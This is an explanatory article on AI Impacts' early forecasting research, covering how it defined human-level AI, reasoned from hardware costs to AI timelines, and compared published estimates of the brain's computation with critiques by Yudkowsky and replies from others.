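# AI Impacts' research on AI timelines, 2014 to 2019

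## What was AI Impacts, and what did it set out to do?

AI Impacts is a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, particularly when AI might match human abilities and how abruptly. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014. Much of its early work concerns AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. People had made such estimates for decades, often as a single overall judgement that others could not break down. Grace and Christiano wanted to build the estimate from parts that others could check separately, such as how much computing a human brain does, how much that computing costs, and how fast the cost is falling.

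### From ranking causes to forecasting AI

AI Impacts grew out of its founders' attempt to rank philanthropic causes by working out which broad areas most deserve a donor's money. AI Impacts describes this as an experiment with structured arguments and repeated discussion. The founders came to think the format was fragile, presumably because an argument laid out as premises leading to a conclusion fails when any one premise fails. They replaced it with a more forgiving format, a "knowledge web", and at the same time narrowed the subject to AI. The considerations about AI risk bore on many decisions, including their own, but hardly anyone had researched or even documented them, and useful projects seemed plentiful.

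*Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research* (Christiano and Grace, 2014), an email exchange of 26 March 2014, gives some idea of where the method came from. Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, put more weight on building up expertise over many years than on quickly finding an opportunity twice as good as the others. He advised researchers to "bite off small questions" and do a solid job of combining the evidence with expert opinion. When Grace suggested that funders ignore such research, he answered that many more people might care if the research were better. He also admitted that his views rested largely on a priori reasoning. The exchange mentions AI only in passing, but his advice describes the later AI Impacts pages rather well.

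The project was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. Grace worked there part-time and Christiano was a frequent collaborator. In January 2015, MIRI used a targeted donation to move the founders' old content to a sturdier site, according to its post *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015).

*The AI Impacts Blog* (Grace 2015), published two days before that announcement, set out two premises. The first is that the details of AI's arrival matter, because a society with seven years' warning should prepare differently from one with seventy, and a week-long transition is a different problem from a decade-long one. The second is that existing data and reasoning can substantially improve guesses about those details. Few people would dispute the point about warning time. The whole project depends on the second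 premise, which can be tested by whether the project's estimates helped people anticipate how AI developed.

Grace planned to approach large questions through much smaller ones. For example, whether AI will pass human level in a sudden spurt depends partly on whether AI software often improves in spurts, which depends in turn on when technologies in general do so. One way to study that is to ask why explosives improved so suddenly with nuclear weapons. A researcher with a library can make progress on the explosives question in a few weeks. Applying the findings to the larger questions is harder, because each step requires a judgement that one kind of technology is a fair guide to another, and explosives are very different from software.

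AI Impacts said its work was intended for AI researchers, philanthropists who fund AI research, and policy-makers. It considered public discussion of the subject "highly fragmented and of limited credibility", and hoped clearer views would help people decide what to fund and what to regulate.

### A part-time researcher's budget

AI Impacts' early grants were small. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to last until September 2015, and $49,310 for the following year from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Together the grants could pay one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. The FLI money came from a contest that distributed about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy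 Project, a large grant-maker, so AI Impacts received roughly 0.7% of the total. FLI's profile of the grant, Kumar's *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (2016), includes the plan for more work comparing the brain with supercomputers, more case studies of abrupt technological progress, and several new projects.

Larger grants came later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor to work on long-term risks, had given over $450,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *AI Impacts*, shows $50,000 of general support in 2020 and $620,000 in 2023. The staff still stayed small. AI Impacts had three regular staff at one point, and its current list of people shows Grace as the only researcher, two people in support roles and eighteen past contributors, including Christiano.

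A group this size could matter because almost nobody else was doing the work. In a report on AI timelines published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a writer who had followed the field since 2011 said that Grace and Christiano had published much of the best recent forecasting work at AI Impacts. The same writer called the field small, so the praise means less than it would in a larger one.

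Today AI Impacts, still led by Grace, runs a recurring survey of AI researchers and publishes a blog and occasional longer reports. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the survey's fourth round, which came out in September 2026, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

### One question to a page

Grace's opening post called the site "something like a (brief) encyclopedia of semi-original AI forecasting research". Each page covered one question or body of evidence, with a summary of what was known and an attempt at a reasonable view. The founders intended to keep revising the pages and to note in them where people disagreed. The blog was for highlighting interesting findings that might otherwise get lost in the network of pages, and for opinion and news about the project.

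For example, AI Impacts estimated on one page that a billion TEPS (a measure of how fast a machine moves information, explained below) cost around $0.26 an hour on a powerful supercomputer, counting only hardware and energy. It added that it did not know whether anyone could buy them more cheaply elsewhere. A journal might well have required an answer before publication, but AI Impacts could post the estimate on its site with the gap acknowledged, and a reader who had a better price could supply it.

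AI Impacts has also waived copyright on its research pages, though not on its blog posts. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong under her announcement, *AI Impacts project*, Grace compared the site to Wikipedia in that others were welcome to use its material.

This was a sensible way for one part-time researcher to work. She could publish a rough estimate in weeks, and someone else could use the figure for, say, the price of computing without accepting the project's views about brains. But somebody had to keep every new page current, and the staff did not grow with the number of pages. AI Impacts' *Featured Articles*, a list of places that cite the project's work, now carries the notice "This page is out-of-date" and a pointer to a newer copy on a wiki. In AI Impacts' *December 2022 updates and fundraising* (2022), the staff explained that their pages had always worked something like a wiki,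 and that a real one would be easier for readers to navigate and for researchers to update. AI Impacts (2023) announced that the move was complete in its newsletter for the first quarter of that year.

Constant revision can also obscure what a page originally said. This matters more for forecasts than for most reference works, because scoring a forecast requires the number as first published. The project's page on the meaning of "human-level AI" gives a publication date of January 2014 and a last update of August 2022, but Grace wrote about it in February 2015 as though it were new. The 2014 date may be a mistake. Either way, the current page does not show which sentences come from the founders' first version and which come from later revisions.

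### At least human-level, at human cost

Forecasting "human-level AI" requires defining it, which is difficult. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) thought that people who call the term misleading have a point. Machine abilities advance at different rates, so by the time an AI acquires the last human skill, it will be far beyond people in many others, as computers already were in arithmetic. The term suggests an AI evenly matched with people, but a machine at least as good as a person at everything would be what we normally think of as extremely superhuman, which is why Grace added "at least".

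The phrase "at human cost" addresses a separate confusion, in which people use the same words for a machine that does what a person does at any price and one that does it for what a person costs. Grace thought that the expensive machine might arrive years before the affordable one, and should arguably excite economists much less. AI Impacts (2014) asks on its definition page whether a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year should count. Such a system would cost 100,000 times as much as a worker who costs $100,000 a year. If its running cost fell tenfold every five years (a rate chosen here for easy arithmetic), it would take 25 years to match the cost of the worker.

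The real gap might not be nearly that long. AI Impacts observed that few computer applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short gap. But it also noted that some do cost more and that an early system might be much slower than a person, and it concluded that nobody could infer much about the gap's length.

The version at any cost suits questions about how the public will react to the first such machine, or whether the machine might acquire resources by illicit means. The version at human cost is better for questions about replacing workers, very fast economic growth, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. It also suits the project's evidence, much of which concerns prices, because the price of computing can be compared with a human wage.

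AI Impacts also considered a looser standard, under which a machine would qualify if it was competitive with a human overall, even if it was superhuman at some things and lacked other abilities. It rejected this standard because companies already pay more for some machines than for an employee. A microscope might then count as superhuman, though it has no agency and does not tend to put people out of work. AI Impacts also did not want a standard so strict that it could never be met as long as a few diners insisted on a human waiter.

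The definition AI Impacts settled on has its own drawback, which the project acknowledged. A machine that surpasses people at nearly everything but lacks one important skill does not qualify, even though it could do most of what makes human-level AI worth forecasting. The milestone may therefore come well after the changes people care about. The project's expert surveys use a closely related definition, "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Portfolio describes the latest survey as still requiring machines to be better and cheaper.

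### The units

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a decimal point. Adding up a till receipt with 31 prices takes 30 additions, or 30 FLOP. FLOPS, with an S, measures speed in floating point operations per second. A shopper who takes five minutes to add up that receipt works at 0.1 FLOPS.

MIPS, millions of instructions per second, is an older measure of computer speed. It counts every elementary step of a program, including steps that do no arithmetic, such as returning to an earlier step if a condition is met. One machine's instruction may accomplish more than another's, so any conversion between MIPS and FLOPS is rough.

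TEPS (traversed edges per second) measures how fast a computer moves information between its parts. Testers give the computer a large network of points joined by links, called edges, and time how quickly it follows the links from point to point. The task involves almost no arithmetic, and most of the work is moving information. One GTEPS is a billion TEPS.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a $3 coffee and a $3,000 holiday are three orders of magnitude apart. AI Impacts states price trends as years per order of magnitude, while people in computing more often use halvings and doublings. A tenfold fall takes about 3.3 halvings, so a price that halves every two years drops by an order of magnitude in roughly 6.6 years.

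Price-performance is computing speed per dollar, usually measured in FLOPS per dollar. The dollars may be the price of the machine or the price of an hour's use, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, a $1,000 computer that lasts three years costs about four cents an hour, before electricity.

Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a computer uses to store each number. A 32-bit number (single precision) holds about seven significant decimal digits, as in a weight of 71.34682 kg, and a 16-bit number (half precision) holds about three, as in 71.3 kg. Chips can usually do more operations per second at lower precision. A rise in FLOPS per dollar may therefore come partly from lower precision, and machines can be compared fairly only at the same precision.

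### The inputs

AI Impacts estimated how much computation the brain performs, in FLOPS, how much it communicates, in TEPS, and what it would cost to match that communication. It also estimated how quickly computing gets cheaper. Together, these estimates give a date when hardware equal to a brain would cost no more than a person. This is not a date for AI, which also needs the right software, but Grace regarded the two as connected. In the FLI profile, Kumar reports Grace's view that we should expect AI later if hardware progress slows from its long-run exponential pace.

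How much later depends on algorithms, so the project also studied how much algorithmic progress had improved results on a fixed amount of computing, first in older fields of computer science and then in neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind modern AI. Spending matters too, because a developer with a bigger budget can train a model on more computing without waiting for prices to fall. AI Impacts also looked at two kinds of evidence that do not depend on computing costs. It studied the history of sudden jumps in other technologies, and it collected other people's predictions, including through its own surveys from 2016.

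## How was hardware evidence meant to constrain a guess about dates?

AI Impacts used "human-level hardware" to mean hardware that does as many computations per second as a human brain and costs no more than a human. Knowing when such hardware will arrive helps a forecaster only if its arrival makes human-level AI more likely. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, a post of 4 April 2015, Grace (2015) argued that it does. Her argument starts from uncertainty about how much hardware matters.

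### A disproportionately likely time

Grace assumed that the brain resembles a very impressive computer, set aside how closely, and asked what happens when large projects can afford as much computation as a brain performs. If the brain uses simple algorithms, human-level AI should follow almost as soon as someone assembles the hardware and makes a modest attempt at brain-like software. If the brain depends on algorithms that nobody has discovered, replacing them with brute force would take "unimaginable warehouses of hardware", and the date when hardware matches the brain is nearly irrelevant. Grace thought that most possibilities lie between these extremes, with hardware and software both helping somewhat.

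She concluded that the arrival of human-level hardware is "a disproportionately likely time for human-level AI to arrive". She did not spell out the reasoning, but an example shows how it works. Suppose that, if hardware is what matters, AI has a 50% chance of arriving in the five years after the threshold and no chance before it. If hardware is irrelevant, AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any five-year period. Someone who thinks there is only a 20% chance that hardware is what matters should still put the probability of AI arriving at 14% in the five years after the threshold, compared with 4% in the five years before. The probability rises at the threshold because the possibility that hardware matters adds to the chance of AI arriving then, while the chance if hardware is irrelevant stays the same throughout.

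The usefulness of hardware evidence depends on knowing when the threshold is reached. Grace found that existing estimates of the brain's computation put it anywhere in a "half-century long haze", part of which had already passed by 2015. She wanted to narrow this range because a higher chance of human-level AI within ten years calls for different preparations than a hardware shortage lasting forty.

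### Trading software for hardware

The April post links to *How AI timelines are estimated* (Grace, 2015), an older discussion of how hardware and software combine, in which Grace had sounded more doubtful. About half of the analyses she and her colleagues had found relied on extrapolating hardware. For example, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whose analysis appears in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, largely on this basis. The usual method was to find the date when brain-equivalent hardware becomes cheap and then add a guess at how long the software will take.

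Grace objected that this treats the brain's hardware as a minimum, even though programmers can often get the same behaviour from different mixtures of hardware and software. She gave the example of the board game Go, in which a sophisticated program, MoGo, played about as well with 64 simulated continuations of a game as a weaker program, FatMan, did with 1,024, though each of FatMan's simulations probably took less computing. If the same is true of software in general, the first human-level AI might use far more or far less hardware than a brain, depending on whether its software is better or worse than what evolution produced.

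The usual method would have predicted human-level chess when computer hardware matched the brain, but computers reached that level much earlier. The comparison is a little unfair, because the brain did not evolve to play chess. But Grace pointed out that it did not obviously evolve to do AI research either, so machines might also take over that work before they have human-level hardware.

A forecaster can express uncertainty about software in years. In 2015 Grace assumed that the price of computing fell about tenfold every four years. If engineers' software is 100 times less efficient than the brain's, they need 100 times the hardware and must wait eight years after the threshold to afford it. Software 100 times more efficient than the brain's would let them build human-level AI eight years before the threshold. This calculation leaves out improvements in software during the wait, but it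 shows why a forecaster might tolerate large errors about software while hardware prices are falling quickly.

How much the threshold matters also depends on how easily software can substitute for hardware. If large improvements in software save only a little hardware, then good and mediocre programs will all need roughly as much hardware as the brain, and AI will probably arrive near the threshold. The threshold is a poor guide if a small improvement in software saves a lot of hardware. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way. She concluded in February that the probability of AI around the threshold was "only moderately elevated", which is consistent with what she wrote in April but more muted.

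She also thought researchers could study the trade-off directly, by measuring how different versions of a program perform on different amounts of hardware. At the time she had seen only partial data of this kind, for chess and Go.

### What an uneventful decade would show

The argument also works in reverse. Grace wrote that if we were sure hardware had passed the human level without incident, we could rule out that hardware is overwhelmingly important, and could start to rule out the milder view that it is pretty important. An early date for human-level hardware therefore suggests early AI if that date is still ahead, but later AI if it is well past. The roboticist Hans Moravec's low estimate of the brain's computation implies that a brain's worth of hardware became cheaper than a well-paid worker in about 2009. Grace noted that if Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software,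 the robot revolution should already have begun.

Grace put no numbers on this inference, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate it. In the example, someone has three hypotheses about hardware, each implying a different yearly chance of human-level AI once the threshold has passed. Ten years then go by without human-level AI.

| Hypothesis | Yearly chance of AI after the threshold | Belief at the threshold | Chance of ten years without AI | Belief ten years later |
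|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware dominates | 25% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Both matter | 5% | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| Software dominates | 1% | 30% | 90% | 47% |

The last column is each starting belief multiplied by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then divided by the total of these products. For the first hypothesis, 20% times 5.6% is 1.1%. The other two products are about 30% and 27%, so the total is 58%, of which 1.1% is about 2%. The ten quiet years nearly eliminate the view that hardware dominates. They barely change belief in the middle view, because they are about as likely under that view as they were overall.

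Expected dates also move later. At the threshold, this person gave AI a 42% chance of arriving within ten years and an even chance within about 14.5 years. After ten years without it, they give it a 27% chance of arriving within the next ten years and an even chance within about the next 25.5 years.

All this assumes that the threshold has passed, which is hard to know when estimates of the brain's computation vary so much. Suppose the same person thinks there is only an even chance that hardware reached the human level ten years ago. If it did not, AI could not have arrived yet under the first hypothesis, and had a 1% chance of arriving each year under the other two. Ten years without AI now reduce the person's belief that hardware dominates only from 20% to 14%. They also reduce the belief that the threshold has passed from 50% to 39%, since AI may be absent because the brain does more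 computing than the estimate allowed. Someone who believes that hardware dominates can always give that explanation, so the reverse inference needs good evidence about the brain as well as the passage of time.

### What Open Philanthropy did with the estimates

Open Philanthropy drew on this research while investigating the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser (2015) reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, and credited Grace and Christiano with much of the best recent forecasting work. He used the dates in Grace's April post to illustrate the most common way of extrapolating trends to human-level AI. In a section he revised in 2016, he said he was inclined to give the whole approach very little weight.

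Some of his reasons were also Grace's. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and he cited her February post on how software can substitute for hardware. He also reported that most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He observed that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could fend for itself outside a laboratory. Forecasters added time for the difficulty of software, but every such allowance he had seen seemed to be based on intuition.

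Muehlhauser also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms. People often credited the recent progress in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) to a good match between certain algorithms and chips designed for computer graphics, so it is not obvious how much of that progress came from hardware. He was mainly concerned that a trend in operations per second leaves out better algorithms and more suitable chips, and he saw no clear way to extrapolate those.

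The extrapolations agreed fairly well with surveys of experts. Muehlhauser found this only "a bit interesting", because Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made such extrapolations famous, and the experts may have taken their dates from them. His own 70% interval for the time until human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years. He knew the project's work well and was sympathetic to it, but the hardware evidence had evidently not narrowed his forecast much.

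### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, went further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that forecasters should throw out such estimates altogether. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what AI Impacts calls human-level AI.) The essay, written as a dialogue with imaginary versions of other forecasters, criticizes Moravec, Kurzweil and a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needed to train an AI partly from the size of the brain. Yudkowsky did not discuss AI Impacts, but his objection applies to any attempt to get a date for AI from the brain's computation.

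He argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing is available, which people can plot and extrapolate; how much researchers know about building minds, which is much harder to plot; and how much computing it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge, about which we know almost nothing. He thought ignorance of any one of these was enough to ruin the prediction. He illustrated this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the minimum IQ today.

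Yudkowsky's best-known argument is an analogy with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they will also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how either would use it.

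He expected AGI to be possible with less computing than a brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do a great deal of work in parallel that a fast chip could do in sequence, often with less computing. The computing required should also keep falling as researchers learn more. At some point it will fall below the amount available, but he did not think anyone could say when.

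One of Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents objected that if a brain-based estimate tells us nothing, it is hard to see how he can also know that it errs towards late dates. Yudkowsky granted that there was "some justice" in this, but replied that the estimates were uninformative and that his own model implied earlier dates for other reasons. He did expect AI soon. According to *Biological Anchors*, an outside summary of the dispute, he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

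Much of this is compatible with what Grace had written in February 2015. His two unknowns, the state of knowledge and the computing needed at each level of knowledge, are the software side of her trade-off. She also said she had no strong reason to consider the brain's hardware a particularly important benchmark. But she still gave the threshold a moderately raised probability and looked for better data, while he thought that using the figure even as the middle of a wide range would distort a forecaster's judgement.

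### The replies

The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay that computing, research effort and time all drive progress in AI. He added that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI and its supporting software had grown by only a few orders of magnitude. He thought plausible ways of dividing the credit for progress gave more to hardware, and cited studies by AI Impacts and others. On this view, a forecaster should use all three inputs but pay the most attention to computing.

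Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that a constant amount of labour can still produce steadily better algorithms. She asked whether anyone could scale up an early chatbot until it competed with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm benefits from extra computing only up to some limit, and that new algorithms matter largely because they raise that limit. This would explain how computing can drive progress even though old programs do not improve much on new machines.

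In Christiano's chess data, modern software would have cut the computing cost of winning the 1995 computer championship about 50-fold, and modern hardware would have cut it much more than 1,000-fold. By that measure hardware contributed more. But he added that software looks far more important for playing at the 2015 level, which the old programs basically cannot reach on any amount of hardware. The relative importance of the two therefore depends on the level of performance, and nobody knows which case human-level AI more closely resembles.

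Christiano objected mainly to the essay's subtitle, *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that showing a method has failed requires comparing it with an alternative, and his impression was that brain-based forecasts had done relatively well, though he said he had only skimmed the essay. Another commenter replied that a criticism can be useful without a replacement method. Christiano agreed but still thought "never works" was too strong.

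Christiano's objection about Moravec was stronger. Yudkowsky had his imaginary Moravec predict AGI for about 2010. Christiano pointed out that the real Moravec projected in 1988 that, if the trend held, a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Christiano took this to imply large effects from AI somewhere between those dates, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also writes about AI timelines, passed on another reader's finding that Moravec promises "human equivalence in 40 years" in his book. If that was the forecast, it was for 2028 and has not failed yet.

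The commenters made a good case that forecasts should take hardware into account. The comparison with electricity is weaker than it looks, because more computing has repeatedly improved AI, while more electricity helps only by powering more computing. But these arguments don't explain why the amount of computing the brain uses should be the amount that matters. Shulman could be right about the importance of hardware even if AGI needs a thousandth of that amount, or a thousand times as much.

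Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of such estimates. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argued that most of Yudkowsky's critique attacks assumptions that Cotra's report does not make. He stated his view of the method's purpose in the title of a further post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. A bound is easier to defend than a central estimate, since engineers may well find a route that needs less computation than the one an estimate assumes. Yudkowsky had already objected in his essay that an estimate gives an upper bound only if the route would work at all, and he doubted that just enlarging the language models of 2021 would produce human-level intelligence.

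A commenter called ESRogs suggested that researchers could make progress on the missing quantity by looking at how much computing past and present AI systems have needed to match people at various tasks. They could then compare that with the brain's computing and see how the ratio changes over time. The ratio would differ from task to task, but even a rough range would let people estimate the software half of the problem. The method would also require a figure for how much computation the brain does.

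## How much computation does the brain perform?

*Brain performance in FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2015) collects published estimates of the brain's computing performance, which range from 10^12 (a trillion) to 10^28 FLOPS, a span of sixteen orders of magnitude. If computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, as Grace assumed at the time, someone who believes the highest figure should expect affordable brain-equivalent hardware 64 years later than someone who believes the lowest.

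AI Impacts noted that it had not investigated this question in detail or substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. Many of the estimates it listed come from a survey in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute. AI Impacts reprinted the survey without checking it, and said that some of the estimates did not look credible even on the surface. It added one figure of its own, roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS, which it derived from an estimate of how much the brain communicates.

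### Scaling up from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina. Scientists understand the retina unusually well, and roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job. The optic nerve carries about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and Moravec judged that the retina processes about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

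The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec scaled by volume, but he also wrote that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons would give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. Volume may be the better guide, because it also reflects the wiring between neurons. Ralph Merkle had used the retina in the same way in 1989 and arrived at 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. The low end of his estimate is the lowest figure in the AI Impacts range.

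Moravec checked his result against chess. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But one third or one three-hundredth might have seemed plausible too, so the check could not have ruled out a tenfold error in either direction.

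To compare this estimate with others, Grace converted it to FLOPS in her post of April 2015. She used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to data on past computers, in which MFLOPS means millions of FLOPS:

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

Raising Moravec's 100 million MIPS to the power 0.89 gives about 13 million, and multiplying by 2.3 gives about 30 million MFLOPS, or 3 × 10^13 FLOPS. The formula is approximate, since Sandberg and Bostrom found that the multiplier varied by at least two orders of magnitude between computers. They thought an exponent of 0.8 was probably safe, which would give about 6 × 10^12 FLOPS. Grace considered the conversion precise enough because a tenfold error would move the date by only about four years.

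In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technologies, made similar comparisons between several narrow tasks performed by newer AI programs and narrow tasks performed by parts of the brain. AI Impacts cites his conclusion that a machine running at 10^15 FLOPS exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity". Using several tasks makes the estimate less dependent on the retina, but the estimate still assumes that the parts of the brain we can imitate are a fair sample of the rest.

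### Counting signals

In 1999, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10^16, which Grace treated as roughly 10^16 FLOPS.

This method needs no comparison with robots, but the result depends heavily on how often the connections are assumed to be active. According to Yudkowsky, a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, which is the rate Kurzweil used, so Kurzweil was in effect counting every connection as active all the time. Robert Freitas had made a similar calculation in 1996 with a tenth as many neurons, each firing ten times a second. He got 10^14 bits per second, 200 times less than Kurzweil's first total. There is also no particular reason to count one signal as one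 calculation.

### Emulating the biology

Sandberg and Bostrom asked what it would take to emulate a brain, meaning to run a computer model that works internally as the brain does. The answer depends on how much biological detail the model needs, so for each level of detail they estimated how many things the computer must keep track of, how many operations it takes to update each one, and how many updates the model needs per second.

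| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments of neurons | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 10^18 chemical quantities | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

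A spiking neural network represents individual neurons and the pulses they send one another. Electrophysiology divides each neuron into small compartments and follows the electrical state of each one, and the metabolome model adds the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in every compartment. Participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered these three levels the most plausible, so AI Impacts quoted 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25. (For the spiking network, the numbers in the table actually multiply to 10^19, though Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^18.)

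A simulation that Eugene Izhikevich ran in 2005 gives a rough check on the spiking network estimate. It had 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections, and 27 processors running at 3 GHz took 50 days to simulate one second of activity, or about 3.5 × 10^17 processor cycles. A cycle is not a floating point operation, but the total is within a factor of three of 10^18.

The 10^28 at the top of the AI Impacts range comes from Jack Tuszynski, who assumed that the brain computes with microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside its cells that switch state within nanoseconds. But according to the table, an emulation that followed single molecules would take 10^43. The top of the range is therefore only the highest figure in the survey, and a more detailed emulation could require far more computation.

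### Three different questions

Most of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Moravec and Drexler asked how much computing a program needs to do what the brain does. Moravec's figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Kurzweil counted the brain's signals, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to copy the brain's machinery.

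*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to show what a copy of the brain would add. The model could imitate the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was absent. A machine can replace a worker without having that worker's memories, so forecasts of human-level AI mostly need an estimate of the computation required to reproduce the brain's abilities. The forum post *On AI and Compute* makes this argument for preferring Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures to the higher ones.

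This explains much of the half-century spread in Grace's April post. Three of her five figures were for emulation. The other two, Moravec's 3 × 10^13 and Kurzweil's 10^16, are about 2.5 orders of magnitude apart, or ten years at the rate of progress she used. The emulation figures still matter to someone who thinks engineers won't work out how the brain does things and will have to copy it.

### Is FLOPS the right unit?

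A reader objected in a comment on the AI Impacts page that measuring a brain in FLOPS is meaningless, because brains do not do arithmetic on floating point numbers and the unit means little until someone specifies the precision. Even for computers, FLOPS measures only one part of the processor. The reader also pointed out that a system can take a lot of computing power to emulate while computing very little itself. Simulating three large molecules and a few thousand smaller ones around them takes a powerful computer, but an ordinary chip from the early 2000s can perfectly emulate the Z80, a much older processor that does far more useful computation than the molecules.

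The best reply is that an estimate in FLOPS need not describe what happens inside the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, assumed only that a computer could do the brain's tasks with enough floating point operations. Similarly, a builder can use a crane's lifting capacity in kilograms to judge whether it can replace a team of labourers, even though labourers and cranes lift in different ways. This answers the objection about floating point numbers, but the example of the molecules is still a good reason not to treat the computation needed for an emulation as the amount a brain performs.

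FLOPS also doesn't measure other things a computer needs just as much, such as memory and fast communication. Carlsmith accepted this limitation and assumed that a machine would have enough of both, but in practice it may not. Storing all the connections in Izhikevich's simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate them at every step.

### Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith's investigation for Open Philanthropy was the most detailed follow-up to this work. It was meant partly to supply figures for Cotra's research on the computing needed to train AI. AI Impacts shared some unpublished research with him, and he consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOPS would be enough to perform cognitive tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. He explained in a summary for Open Philanthropy that the machine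 would not have to resemble the brain internally.

Carlsmith relied most on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. This is less demanding than emulation because the model can leave out any detail that makes no difference to the task. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a brain has 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), each synapse carries one signal a second, and modelling the effect of a signal takes ten operations. The model would then need 10^15 FLOPS. Carlsmith found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 plausible. The true figure might be higher, because the brain also signals in other ways, including through chemicals that spread widely between cells and perhaps through glia, the cells that support neurons, but he thought the arguments for lower numbers were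 stronger.

Carlsmith's functional method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, as Moravec did. He gave it less weight because nobody knows exactly how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does, or how well the retina represents the rest of the brain. Some recent neural network models of retinal cells pointed to higher numbers. Estimates from the visual cortex, which processes what we see, gave him weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 was not much too low.

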